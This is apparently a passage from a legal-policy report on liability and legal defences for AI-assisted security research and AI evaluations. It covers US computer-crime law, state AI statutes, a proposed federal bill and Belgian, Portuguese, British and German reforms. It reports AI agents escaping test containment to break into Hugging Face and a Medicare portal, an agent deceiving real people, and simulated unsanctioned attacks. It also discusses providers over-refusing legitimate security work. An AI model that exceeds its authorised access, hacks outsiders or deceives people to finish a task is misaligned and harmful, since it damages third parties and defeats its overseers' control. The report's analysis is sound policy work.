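| Condition | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw | Probably not met, because the agents entered Hugging Face to find answers to their exercises | Probably not met, because the agent targeted the project to complete its exercise |
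| Work designed to avoid harm | Arguable at first because OpenAI tried to isolate the agents, but less so after the warnings | Doubtful, because the agents had open internet access and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone |
| Results used primarily to promote security or safety | Arguable, because OpenAI uses them to design safeguards | Arguable, because AISI uses them to warn about dangerous abilities |

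OpenAI has a better argument than AISI that it met the condition on avoiding harm, even though its agents did far more damage, because the condition depends on how the work was designed. OpenAI had built barriers between its agents and the internet, while AISI had deliberately left the connection open. But a prosecutor could reply that OpenAI knew by July 5 that its barriers had failed.

The purpose condition is the larger obstacle, as it is for any evaluator who studies a model rather than the system it attacks. OpenAI reported flaws that its agents had found in other companies' software, but finding them was a by-product of the test.

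The policy may make little difference to an evaluator whose agent escapes, because the CFAA has an intent requirement. If nobody intended the access, the evaluator probably committed no CFAA access offense that a prosecutor could decline to charge.

### Official action and the civil lawsuit

The FBI had not announced an investigation by September 24, 2026, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News. At a congressional hearing the week before, FBI Director Kash Patel said the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", which would exclude both OpenAI and AISI. Attorney General Todd Blanche made a less specific promise to investigate if anyone associated with AI broke criminal law. In early October, CyberScoop still discussed charges against the companies as a hypothetical.

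An executive order issued in June 2026, a month before the intrusion, directed the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues warned that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards might face greater legal exposure as a result. The order can change which cases prosecutors pursue first, but it cannot remove the CFAA's intent requirement.

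Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the incidents, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that AI companies should not get exemptions from liability.

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court over the Hugging Face intrusion. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

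According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on California's computer-crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. This wording suits the case better than the CFAA's because it covers causing access and requires knowledge instead of intent. LASST also cites a California law, in force since January, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

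LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 support part of that claim, but they do not show that OpenAI knew its agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI says it learned that on July 20.

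LASST may also have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue. California's computer-crime law gives the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data the right to bring a civil claim, and the intrusion was into Hugging Face's systems.

### The Medicare portal breach

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website on June 19, three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, while researching medical spending rather than during a hacking test. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

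OpenAI later found the breach while reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, so the task may have been part of another kind of evaluation or training. But nobody had asked the agent to attack anything, and the task was not meant to measure its hacking ability. A protection written for security evaluators should therefore not cover this breach, even though the agent's conduct looks similar.

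OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he did not believe the agent had reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but did not email Services Australia until September 10, and then used an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

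### Would liability deter useful tests?

Evaluators can reasonably argue that heavy liability would discourage tests the public needs. Before more capable models became widely available, AISI's test showed that a model would deceive real people to complete a task. If every escape could lead to criminal charges, an evaluator might leave the safeguards on and underestimate what a model can do. Small evaluators would have the most reason to stop testing, because they could not easily pay for a legal defense.

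So far, evaluators have found ways to keep testing with less risk to outsiders. In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its hacking classifiers off in scenarios that another AI system fully simulated, so none of its actions reached the real world. The model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

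Attacks in a simulation are harder to interpret, because the model may have detected that the maintainer it attacked isn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 also described its real targets as simulated. Evaluators can therefore learn a lot from simulations without exposing strangers to the agent, though they may still need some tests with limited internet access.

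The argument against immunity is that outsiders would bear the harm from an evaluator's mistakes. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair a break-in, and a student spotted malware that AISI's staff had missed. Uren (2026) argues in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* that incidents like these resemble foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. The prospect of paying damages might have changed OpenAI's decision in June to let the test continue.

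Liability can also discourage a company from looking for past incidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar review. Each discovery gives future plaintiffs evidence of what the company knew. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and containment measures, because these records can help defend against a claim of recklessness. But the records can count against a company that received a warning and continued anyway.

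On balance, the deterrence argument supports protecting evaluators from criminal charges more than from lawsuits. The CFAA's intent requirement already shields an evaluator from most charges over an agent's accidental escape. If Congress weakens that requirement for AI agents, it could exempt evaluators who contain their agents, monitor them live and promptly notify anyone affected. Evaluators would still have to pay for harm they carelessly caused, which would give them a reason to stop a test at the first alert.

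## State AI laws and the federal bill on AI agents

Two senators want to loosen the CFAA's intent requirement so that the law covers companies whose AI agents hack computers. Several states have already passed laws that require large AI developers to plan for disasters, including cyberattacks.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills from seven states. By August 2026, four of them had become law, in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. Measures like these require large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, a written plan for handling catastrophic risks. The developers must also assess and reduce those risks and report incidents. Some states require audits.

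Under the four laws, developers must plan for a cyberattack only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The laws also apply to few companies. New York's threshold, for example, is $500 million in annual revenue. But those companies run many of the models that security workers depend on.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 | Harm threshold | Attacks it describes |
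|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Those by a model acting without meaningful human oversight |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Law | Same | Same, but only if the access is unauthorized |
| Massachusetts S 3228 | In negotiation between the two chambers | Same | Same as California |
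| Michigan HB 4668 | Bill | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Those that a model conducts or assists |
| Illinois HB 3506 | In committee since April 2025 | Same as Michigan | Same as Michigan |
| New Jersey A 5275 / S 4446 | Bill | 25 deaths | Does not name cyberattacks |

None of these measures places a duty on security researchers, creates an offense they could commit or makes them liable for anything. They also lack a safe harbor for authorized, good-faith research that uses an AI model, so a penetration tester can't cite California's law, for example, when a provider's classifier blocks a request.

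### Three descriptions of a cyberattack

Michigan's bill has the broadest wording. It would require developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). This wording applies regardless of who authorized the access or why.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, reports that Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an AI-assisted attack at a Senate hearing in September 2026. He said an AI model guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on its logins. A law that covered only models acting alone might miss an attack like this because a person was directing it, which is a reason to cover models that assist attackers too.

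California's law describes a model that carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That wording plainly excludes a tester who directs a model step by step, but it is less clear whether it covers an AI agent that runs overnight on its own.

Connecticut uses the same formula as California but also defines a cyberattack. The definition requires access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", and the access must impair the integrity or availability of data or a system. disclose.io recommends this definition to other states because it excludes authorized tests.

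The Connecticut definition also seems to leave out many data thefts, because someone who breaks in and copies customer records without changing anything has not impaired the records' integrity or availability. For the same reason, it seems to leave out a researcher who reads one file on a stranger's server to confirm a flaw. Both acts could still violate the CFAA.

### One penetration test under all three

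Suppose an insurer hires a testing firm to attack its claims website. The insurer signs a scope document in which it lists the servers involved and accepts the risk of a short outage. The firm's AI agent starts at midnight and works from the list without supervision. It finds a flaw, runs an exploit and takes the site offline for ten minutes. The firm's staff read the agent's report in the morning.

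**Michigan.** If the test counts as a cyberattack, it fits the description because a model conducted it. It would still fit if a person typed every command, since the model would be assisting. The firm could argue that "cyberattack" already implies a lack of permission, but the description itself doesn't distinguish between a criminal and a tester with a signed scope.

**California.** Nobody was watching the agent at midnight, so the test may count as lacking meaningful supervision. The firm could reply that it did supervise the agent meaningfully, because it chose the targets, set the limits in advance and could have stopped the agent. The firm would have a much easier case if a tester had approved each exploit before the agent ran it.

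In Connecticut, the test is not a cyberattack, even though it impaired the website's availability, because the insurer authorized it. That could change if the scope had forbidden outages, or if the agent had gone beyond the listed targets and crashed a server belonging to the insurer's cloud supplier.

A ten-minute outage at an insurer is far below the harm threshold in any of these measures. Even if the test fits the description of an attack, the model's developer has no specific duty to prevent it, and the testing firm has no duty at all. The wording matters mainly because it may influence which requests a developer considers too dangerous to answer.

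Connecticut's definition excludes authorized tests from the risks that a developer must plan for, but a developer can comply with the law and still refuse to help a testing firm. A safe harbor, as disclose.io points out, would go further and bar the developer from treating an authorized test as misuse.

Michigan's bill excludes developing and evaluating a foundation model from its definition of "deploy". This protects a lab that tests its own model, but not someone who uses that model to test another company's website.

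### Do these laws lead companies to block more requests?

disclose.io argues that laws about disasters can still affect everyday security work. A developer can't wait for a billion-dollar attack before it acts, so it has to control the abilities that might make one possible. Those abilities include finding flaws and writing exploits, which a penetration tester also needs for a small client. A developer with a documented duty to reduce cyberattack risk has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and most of the measures give it no reason to check for authorization first.

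disclose.io labels this an inference, since no state requires companies to block such requests. It also acknowledges that AI companies were refusing to help with offensive hacking before legislators drafted any of these bills. Its claim is the more modest one that the laws give existing blocks a legal justification and bring them to the attention of company boards.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The best evidence is that Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back with a stricter classifier after the federal government imposed export controls on the model. This shows that government pressure can lead a company to tighten its safeguards, but losing the right to sell a model abroad is a much stronger threat than having to write a safety framework.

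Some evidence suggests that AI companies became less restrictive after California's law took effect in January 2026. In the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their programs for verified defenders, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked far fewer requests in early tests than the previous model. If the law did lead the companies to block more, other factors had a larger effect.

The effect of the state laws would be difficult to isolate. The companies generally offer the same models across the country, so a researcher couldn't simply compare refusals in California with refusals in Texas. Better evidence would be a safety framework that cites one of the laws as the reason for a particular block, or refusal rates for the same security requests before and after a law took effect.

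The laws could also encourage developers to verify their users, because developers must reduce the risk of a catastrophic attack and verification is one way to do so. Legislators could make verification more likely by stating that verified access for authorized testers is an acceptable way to meet this duty.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The state laws concern catastrophes, but the federal bill would apply to much smaller hacks. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. The bill would amend the CFAA to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

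Reports differed on whether the senators had introduced the bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had. A day later, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described only plans to introduce it. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced".

#### What state of mind it requires

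An operator would be liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

Both standards are easier to prove than the ones in the present CFAA, and the developer standard is close to negligence.

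The operator standard is less clear, because summaries of the bill describe it differently. In Mills's version, "knowingly" seems to apply to running the agent, a condition almost every operator would meet. In 葉's version, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage, which would be much harder to prove. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley wanted users to be liable for "reckless deployment", which applies recklessness to the person instead of the agent. That reading makes the most legal sense, since recklessness normally means a person knew of a risk and ignored it.

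The difference could decide a case like OpenAI's. Its staff knowingly ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and they had received several warnings, so a prosecutor could seriously argue that they deployed the agents recklessly. It would be much harder to show that they knew the agents would cause damage at another company.

#### Whether it protects testers

Neither Mills nor 葉 mentions an exemption for authorized testing or good-faith research. An authorized test might not need one. If the bill keeps the CFAA's requirement that access or damage be unauthorized, the firm testing the insurer's website commits no offense as long as its agent stays within the authorized scope.

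The bill would make more difference when an agent goes outside the list and, for example, damages the cloud supplier's server. Under the current CFAA, the firm can say that it never intended that access, but under the bill it might have to show that it hadn't been reckless, for example because it had restricted the agent's network access and monitored its logs.

The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy might still help a good-faith researcher. But according to 葉, the bill would also give state attorneys general the power to prosecute, and the policy doesn't bind them. Mills reports that on September 30, California's attorney general opened an inquiry into OpenAI's agents.

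The bill could also treat testers differently depending on their tools. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, told Johnson that it was unclear whether amending the CFAA would help, since laws like it are supposed to be "technology neutral". A tester whose ordinary scanning script accidentally damaged a stranger's server could rely on the intent requirement, but might not be able to if an AI agent did the same damage. An exemption for testers who have permission and take reasonable steps to contain their agents would reduce that difference.

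#### How it might affect access to models

disclose.io's argument about blocking would apply more strongly to this bill than to the state laws. The bill's published summaries mention no billion-dollar threshold, and it would threaten developers with criminal penalties. A developer that must show "reasonable safeguards" against hacking has an obvious reason to block more security requests. It might also hesitate to relax its blocks for verified testers, or to switch them off for an evaluator, unless the bill made clear that doing so can be reasonable.

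Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, so a court would have to decide which safeguards were reasonable for a developer that gives up control of its model. If developers stopped releasing such models in response, companies in Hugging Face's position would lose their fallback. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had already urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that the models strengthen defense.

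### The case for the bill and the alternatives

Hawley mainly argues that an AI agent is a product. He told the Senate hearing that if a company makes an agent "in a reckless kind of way" and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, its makers should be responsible. He expects liability to make companies take safety more seriously. Murphy stresses punishment and wants executives to face possible prison time if their companies' products cause harm.

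Supporters can also point to a gap in the law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

The Trump administration also favors liability but thinks existing law is sufficient. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that lawsuits under current law work better than new rules. Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee put more weight on competing with China.

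Testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm partly supports the administration. He told the subcommittee that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already be used against AI companies, and that the common law can adapt to new situations. But he saw gaps. According to LaCasse, he suggested giving consumers a right under the CFAA to sue AI developers and deployers over an agent's cyberattack, and making those companies strictly liable (liable even if they were careful) for serious injuries or deaths.

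Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so they could not cite their safeguards as a defense. They would still have a financial reason to avoid risky uses, and the bill might make them even more cautious about penetration testing than the Hawley-Murphy bill would.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advised lawmakers to focus on the risks that the recent incidents had shown. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, wrote that long-established security practices, such as stronger isolation and monitoring, could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face intrusion. They want any new law to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies can't take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

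This approach would probably suit defenders better than a general duty to stop models from hacking. Rules on isolation and monitoring apply to whoever runs an agent, so they would have covered the tests at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They also wouldn't give a provider a new reason to refuse an incident responder who needs a model to decode an attacker's logs.

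## Legal defenses for security researchers outside the United States

Belgium and Portugal have each enacted a legal defense for good-faith security researchers, which none of the American bills would provide. People in both countries may test a website without the owner's permission if they meet a list of conditions. Britain and Germany have promised similar reforms but have been slow to deliver them.

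Researchers in all four countries need legal protection even before they touch anyone else's computer, because each country has offenses aimed at attack tools themselves.

### Offenses aimed at attack tools

The model for these offenses is article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in November 2001. Portugal signed it at once and ratified it in 2010, according to the Council of Europe's *Portugal Cybercrime legislation* (2020). Under article 6, countries agree to punish people who make, sell, distribute, possess or obtain for use a program designed or adapted primarily for hacking. The person must act intentionally and "without right", and intend that someone use the program for an offense such as illegal access.

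Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime excludes programs that people make or hold for purposes other than committing computer offenses, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". This wording clearly covers a penetration tester with a signed scope. It is a poor fit for researchers who test systems without permission, because unauthorized access is usually an offense whatever the motive. If a researcher writes an exploit to get into a stranger's server and warn the owner, the exploit is still a tool for committing that offense.

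Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 carries a maximum of two years in prison. It applies to three kinds of conduct:

- making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool, intending that someone use it for a hacking offense
- supplying or offering a tool, believing that someone is likely to use it for such an offense
- obtaining a tool, intending to use it for such an offense or to have it supplied for one

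The ban on supplying a tool that the supplier believes will probably be used in a crime is the widest, because it applies even if the supplier doesn't want the crime to happen. A researcher who emails an exploit to the manufacturer of the faulty product faces little legal risk, but one who posts the code publicly before a patch exists might have to explain what they expected readers to do with it.

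Section 202c of the German criminal code punishes, with up to two years in prison, anyone who prepares an offense of unauthorized access or interception by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this covers only programs that someone built or altered in order to commit such offenses, not every program a criminal could use. The German Informatics Society has objected to section 202c since 2007, according to its white paper *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026).

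As under US law, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the code. Someone who prompts a model for an exploit has at least obtained it, which is enough for the British and German offenses if they have the required intent. The prompts could show that intent. For example, a request that names a bank's login page is evidence of a plan to attack the bank. A request for a script to test the user's own server points to lawful use. An evaluator whose model writes hundreds of exploits for a sealed practice network is not preparing any offense.

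An AI company might also worry about section 3A, since its model supplies the exploit. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company believed a crime was likely to follow, which is hard when a model answers automatically. Even so, section 3A gives the company another reason to check who its users are.

### The conditions in Belgium and Portugal

Belgium legalized uninvited security research in 2023 by amending its 2019 network security law. Any person or company can use the protection, including employees of the tested organization, according to DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023). An April 2024 law now contains the rules; it took effect that October and kept the 2023 conditions, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025). That law implements the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, but Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian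 law* notes that the protection also covers testing organizations that NIS2 does not regulate.

In 2023, a Portuguese law on criminal policy let people report flaws to the national incident response team, even anonymously (PTSOC (2023)). But ECIJA's *Ethical Hackers and Cybercrime* notes that any unauthorized access could in theory count as a crime, which would include uninvited testing. In December 2025 the government published Decree-Law 125/2025, which exempts good-faith researchers from punishment for unauthorized access and interception.

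The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national agency that receives vulnerability reports, publishes the Belgian conditions in detail. *A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025) and *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (ThaiCERT, 2025) summarize the Portuguese conditions.

| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No intent to defraud or harm, and no attempt to sell the findings without a prior agreement | Solely to find flaws the researcher didn't create, with no gain beyond normal professional pay |
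| Proportionality | Only what is necessary to verify a flaw and report it | Only what is proportionate to finding the flaw, with no disruption or harm |
| Reporting | A short notice to the owner and the Centre within 24 hours, and a full report within 72 | Immediately, to the system's owner, the holder of any data and the national cybersecurity authority |
| Data | As little as possible, deleted within a reasonable time after the report | No unnecessary copying, and deletion within 10 days of the fix |
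| Techniques | Malware, denial-of-service attacks, phishing, other social engineering, password theft and brute force may be disproportionate, depending on context | Bans denial-of-service attacks, phishing, other social engineering, credential theft and installing malware |
| Publication | Only with the Centre's consent | Confidential throughout the process |

The Belgian deadlines run from when the researcher should reasonably have known about a potential flaw, after a reasonable period to check it, so researchers don't have to report every suspicion within a day. But a researcher who misses a deadline loses the protection. The full report must include the steps to reproduce the flaw and the tools used, presumably including any AI model. The Centre also advises researchers to keep logs and, where possible, to identify themselves to the organization during the test.

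Belgium also accepts that researchers need tools. The Centre lists "the development or possession of hacking tools" among the acts that can be proportionate, along with unauthorized access itself. A researcher who meets the conditions therefore has a defense to charges over both the exploit and the break-in, which article 6's reference to "authorised testing" doesn't clearly provide. Outside the procedure, it is illegal even to hold an exploit that someone else obtained through an unauthorized intrusion, according to the Centre's *FAQ on the legal vulnerability reporting procedure*.

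A few targets remain off limits without a written agreement, including Belgium's intelligence services, police, military, courts and most sensitive nuclear sites.

Researchers will probably resent Belgium's control over publication more than its other conditions. They may discuss a type of flaw in general terms, but they need the Centre's permission to identify the organization or explain how the attack works. If the Centre doesn't refuse within 90 days of a formal request, they may treat publication as authorized. A company therefore can't block publication forever by ignoring a report, though the Centre could still refuse permission.

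Accounts of the Portuguese law differ on financial gain and on whom to notify. Woolslayer writes that researchers may seek no "improper" financial gain, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* describes a ban on acting for economic advantage. The stricter version is the safer assumption for a researcher who hopes for a reward that no one has promised. Infosecurity Magazine names the data protection regulator as the body to notify, while Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* and Woolslayer name the cybersecurity authority, and notifying both would take little effort.

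Both laws protect people who look for vulnerabilities, so they would not easily cover an incident responder who enters a stranger's server to recover an attacker's logs, or an evaluator whose AI agent escapes its test environment.

### Evidence from practice

The Belgian government used the procedure itself when it ran its Hack The Government 2024 event under the April 2024 law (news.belgium.be, 2024), and the Centre thanks its best reporters on a public Wall of Fame. *Cybersecurity 2025* (De Smedt, de France and colleagues, 2025) reports that the coalition agreement for 2025 to 2029 would also let law enforcement work with ethical hackers. These examples suggest official support for the law, but they don't show how often companies have filed complaints anyway or how a judge would apply the proportionality test.

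There is even less evidence from Portugal, where the decree-law came into force only on April 3, 2026 (ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026)). Notifications about vulnerable systems to CNCS, the national cybersecurity center, grew by almost 300% between 2021 and 2025. That growth came before the exemption, so a further rise in 2026 would not by itself show that the law was working.

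### An AI-assisted test of a web shop

Suppose a researcher buys a lamp online and notices that the invoice's web address ends in an order number. Changing the number might reveal someone else's invoice. The researcher asks an AI model for a short script that requests one other invoice, runs it and sees a stranger's name and address. They email the shop that afternoon.

**Belgium.** If the shop's systems are in Belgium, the researcher is probably protected as long as they also notify the Centre within 24 hours and send the full report to both the shop and the Centre within 72 hours. One invoice is enough to prove the flaw. If the script had downloaded a thousand, the researcher would have done far more than necessary, and it would be a poor excuse that the model wrote the script that way.

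Without the Centre's consent, researchers may not give "third parties not involved in the research" details from the report that identify the organization or the flaw. It is uncertain whether these third parties include a company that hosts an AI model. The researcher is also responsible under EU data protection law for what happens to the stranger's name and address. They could avoid both problems by describing the flaw to the model without naming the shop or pasting in the invoice, or by running an open-weight model on their own machine.

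The outcome is less certain in Portugal because, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the researcher must not violate protected personal data. Seeing some data can't always remove the legal protection, since the law also sets rules for reporting and deleting it. The researcher would have to tell the shop, the customer and the cybersecurity authority immediately. They would also have to delete the data within ten days of the fix, which could be difficult if they had pasted the invoice into a hosted model, because the provider might keep it longer.

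The researcher has no such defense in Britain. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offense to make a computer do something in order to access data, knowing the access is unauthorized, even if the motive is helpful. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had tested a tsunami appeal's website because he feared it was fake, and fined him £400. The web shop researcher could face a second charge under section 3A for obtaining the script. Prosecutors might well decide that charging someone over a single invoice was not in the public interest, but the researcher would be relying on their judgment.

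A researcher could reduce the risk in all three countries by opening two accounts and testing whether one can read the other's invoice. This would confirm the same flaw without exposing a real customer's data.

### Reform in Britain and Germany

On December 3, 2025, Dan Jarvis, then Britain's security minister, promised a statutory defense for researchers who "meet certain safeguards". According to Woolslayer, the proposal would help someone who tests a system, finds a flaw and reports it responsibly, even if their access was unauthorized.

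A year later there was still no such defense. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government expected to introduce a National Security Bill in 2027 that would reform the Computer Misuse Act. Some people feared that the proposed reforms would fail to protect researchers. The bill may also be delayed, since Britain's last major cybersecurity bill took more than four years to reach Parliament.

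How much the defense helps researchers depends on its safeguards and which work it covers. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, has long wanted protection for threat intelligence as well as vulnerability research. A defense limited to finding and reporting flaws would not protect an analyst who examines a server that criminals control.

In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry published a draft law under which access would not count as unauthorized if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone who could fix it or to the federal cybersecurity office, and if the access was necessary to find the flaw. Section 202c of the criminal code punishes only preparing an offense, so the change would probably also have protected researchers who wrote an exploit for such a test. The governing coalition collapsed that month, and parliament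 never passed the draft.

Germany's next coalition promised legal certainty for cybersecurity research in its founding agreement. In August 2026 Petersen and colleagues were still urging it to act, after three workshops and several interviews with researchers, the car industry and civil society groups. They mainly object that the law ignores whether a person wanted to cause harm. They also examine trade secret and copyright law, so a change to the criminal code alone might not satisfy them.

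Their leading example is the Modern Solution case. In 2021 an IT specialist found a serious flaw in the company's e-commerce software and checked it himself. The courts convicted him for accessing password-protected systems. Petersen and colleagues write that companies often thank people who report flaws, but that this case and the unclear law deter researchers from contacting companies directly. Some researchers send their reports through the federal cybersecurity office or the Chaos Computer Club, a volunteer hackers' association, and both now receive too many. Others report themselves to the authorities.

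### A statute compared with a charging policy

Unlike the US Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, a statutory defense binds the courts, and a government can't withdraw it by revising a manual for prosecutors. But Belgian researchers still can't be certain in advance that they are protected, because only the courts can make a final decision. The Centre can review whether they met the conditions, where necessary with prosecutors.

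The American policy is more forgiving in that it sets no reporting deadline and bans no technique by name. A researcher who falls ill and reports a flaw after four days could still satisfy a federal prosecutor, but would have missed both of Belgium's deadlines. A statute with a good-faith exception for late reports would combine the advantages of the two.

The countries also differ on whether companies can take legal action against researchers. The Centre describes Belgium's protection as covering civil as well as criminal law, though researchers remain liable for acts that go beyond its conditions. Portugal's exemption makes conduct "not punishable", a criminal-law term, so a company might still be able to sue for damages. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act gives companies no right to sue, but in England and Wales they can bring a private prosecution. Even if a policy instructed public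 prosecutors there not to charge researchers, companies could still prosecute them unless public prosecutors took over the case and stopped it.

A defense to hacking charges does not protect researchers from other legal threats. In interviews described by Pisaniello and colleagues, British and American researchers mentioned defamation more often than the Computer Misuse Act. Pisaniello and colleagues suggest that governments do more to pass on reports for researchers who need protection. The Belgian agency already does some of this and accepts anonymous reports.

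Work that crosses borders is the hardest to protect. The Belgian law covers only systems in Belgium, wherever the researcher or the company is based, so a Belgian who tests a server in Dublin cannot use its procedure. Researchers often can't tell from outside where a website's data is stored. If the web shop rented servers in Belgium, Ireland and Virginia, the researcher might have a defense in Belgium and could hope that US federal prosecutors would follow their own policy. Neither the Belgian defense nor the federal policy would bind a prosecutor in Dublin or a state prosecutor in Virginia.

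## Arguments for and against protection specific to AI-assisted work

Most existing protections depend on permission, intent or good faith, regardless of the tools a person uses. How well they protect someone who uses an AI model depends on that person's job. The table shows how American law and the AI companies' current rules treat incident responders, penetration testers and evaluators.

| Person | Threat | What protects them | What does not |
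|---|---|---|---|
| Incident responder | Prosecution | The employer's permission to examine its own systems | Being the victim, if they enter the attacker's server without permission |
| | Lawsuit | The same permission | A good motive, if they give an AI company other people's private data |
| | Block by a provider | Approval for defensive access, or an open-weight model | The fact that the work is legal |
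| Penetration tester | Prosecution | A scope signed by someone entitled to give permission | The client's signature, if the server belongs to someone else |
| | Lawsuit | The client's authorization and any promise not to sue | Verified access, which may add a debt to the AI company |
| | Block by a provider | Approval for offensive access, mostly open only to organizations | The signed scope alone |
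| Evaluator | Prosecution | A sealed practice network, and the CFAA's intent requirement if an agent escapes | Probably not the 2022 charging policy, which fits the study of a model badly |
| | Lawsuit | Consent from the owner of every system the agent reaches | The intent requirement, if the victim sues for negligence |
| | Block by a provider | The developer's agreement to relax or switch off its safeguards | An ordinary account |

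The responder mainly needs access to a model, while the evaluator mainly needs to know who will be liable if an agent escapes, so one new rule is unlikely to help both. The responder also faces an old legal limit unrelated to AI. According to Lawfare, *Van Buren* probably does not permit defensive measures that depend on entering an attacker's systems without permission.

### The case for new protection

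Courts have barely begun to decide who is responsible for what an AI agent does. The first appeals court ruling to address the question under the CFAA came in August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that can find products on Amazon at a user's request. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome on the site, then sued under the CFAA and California's computer-crime law.

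The Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read that word to mean a person. They treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool and the user as the person who accessed Amazon's computers. It mattered that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon.

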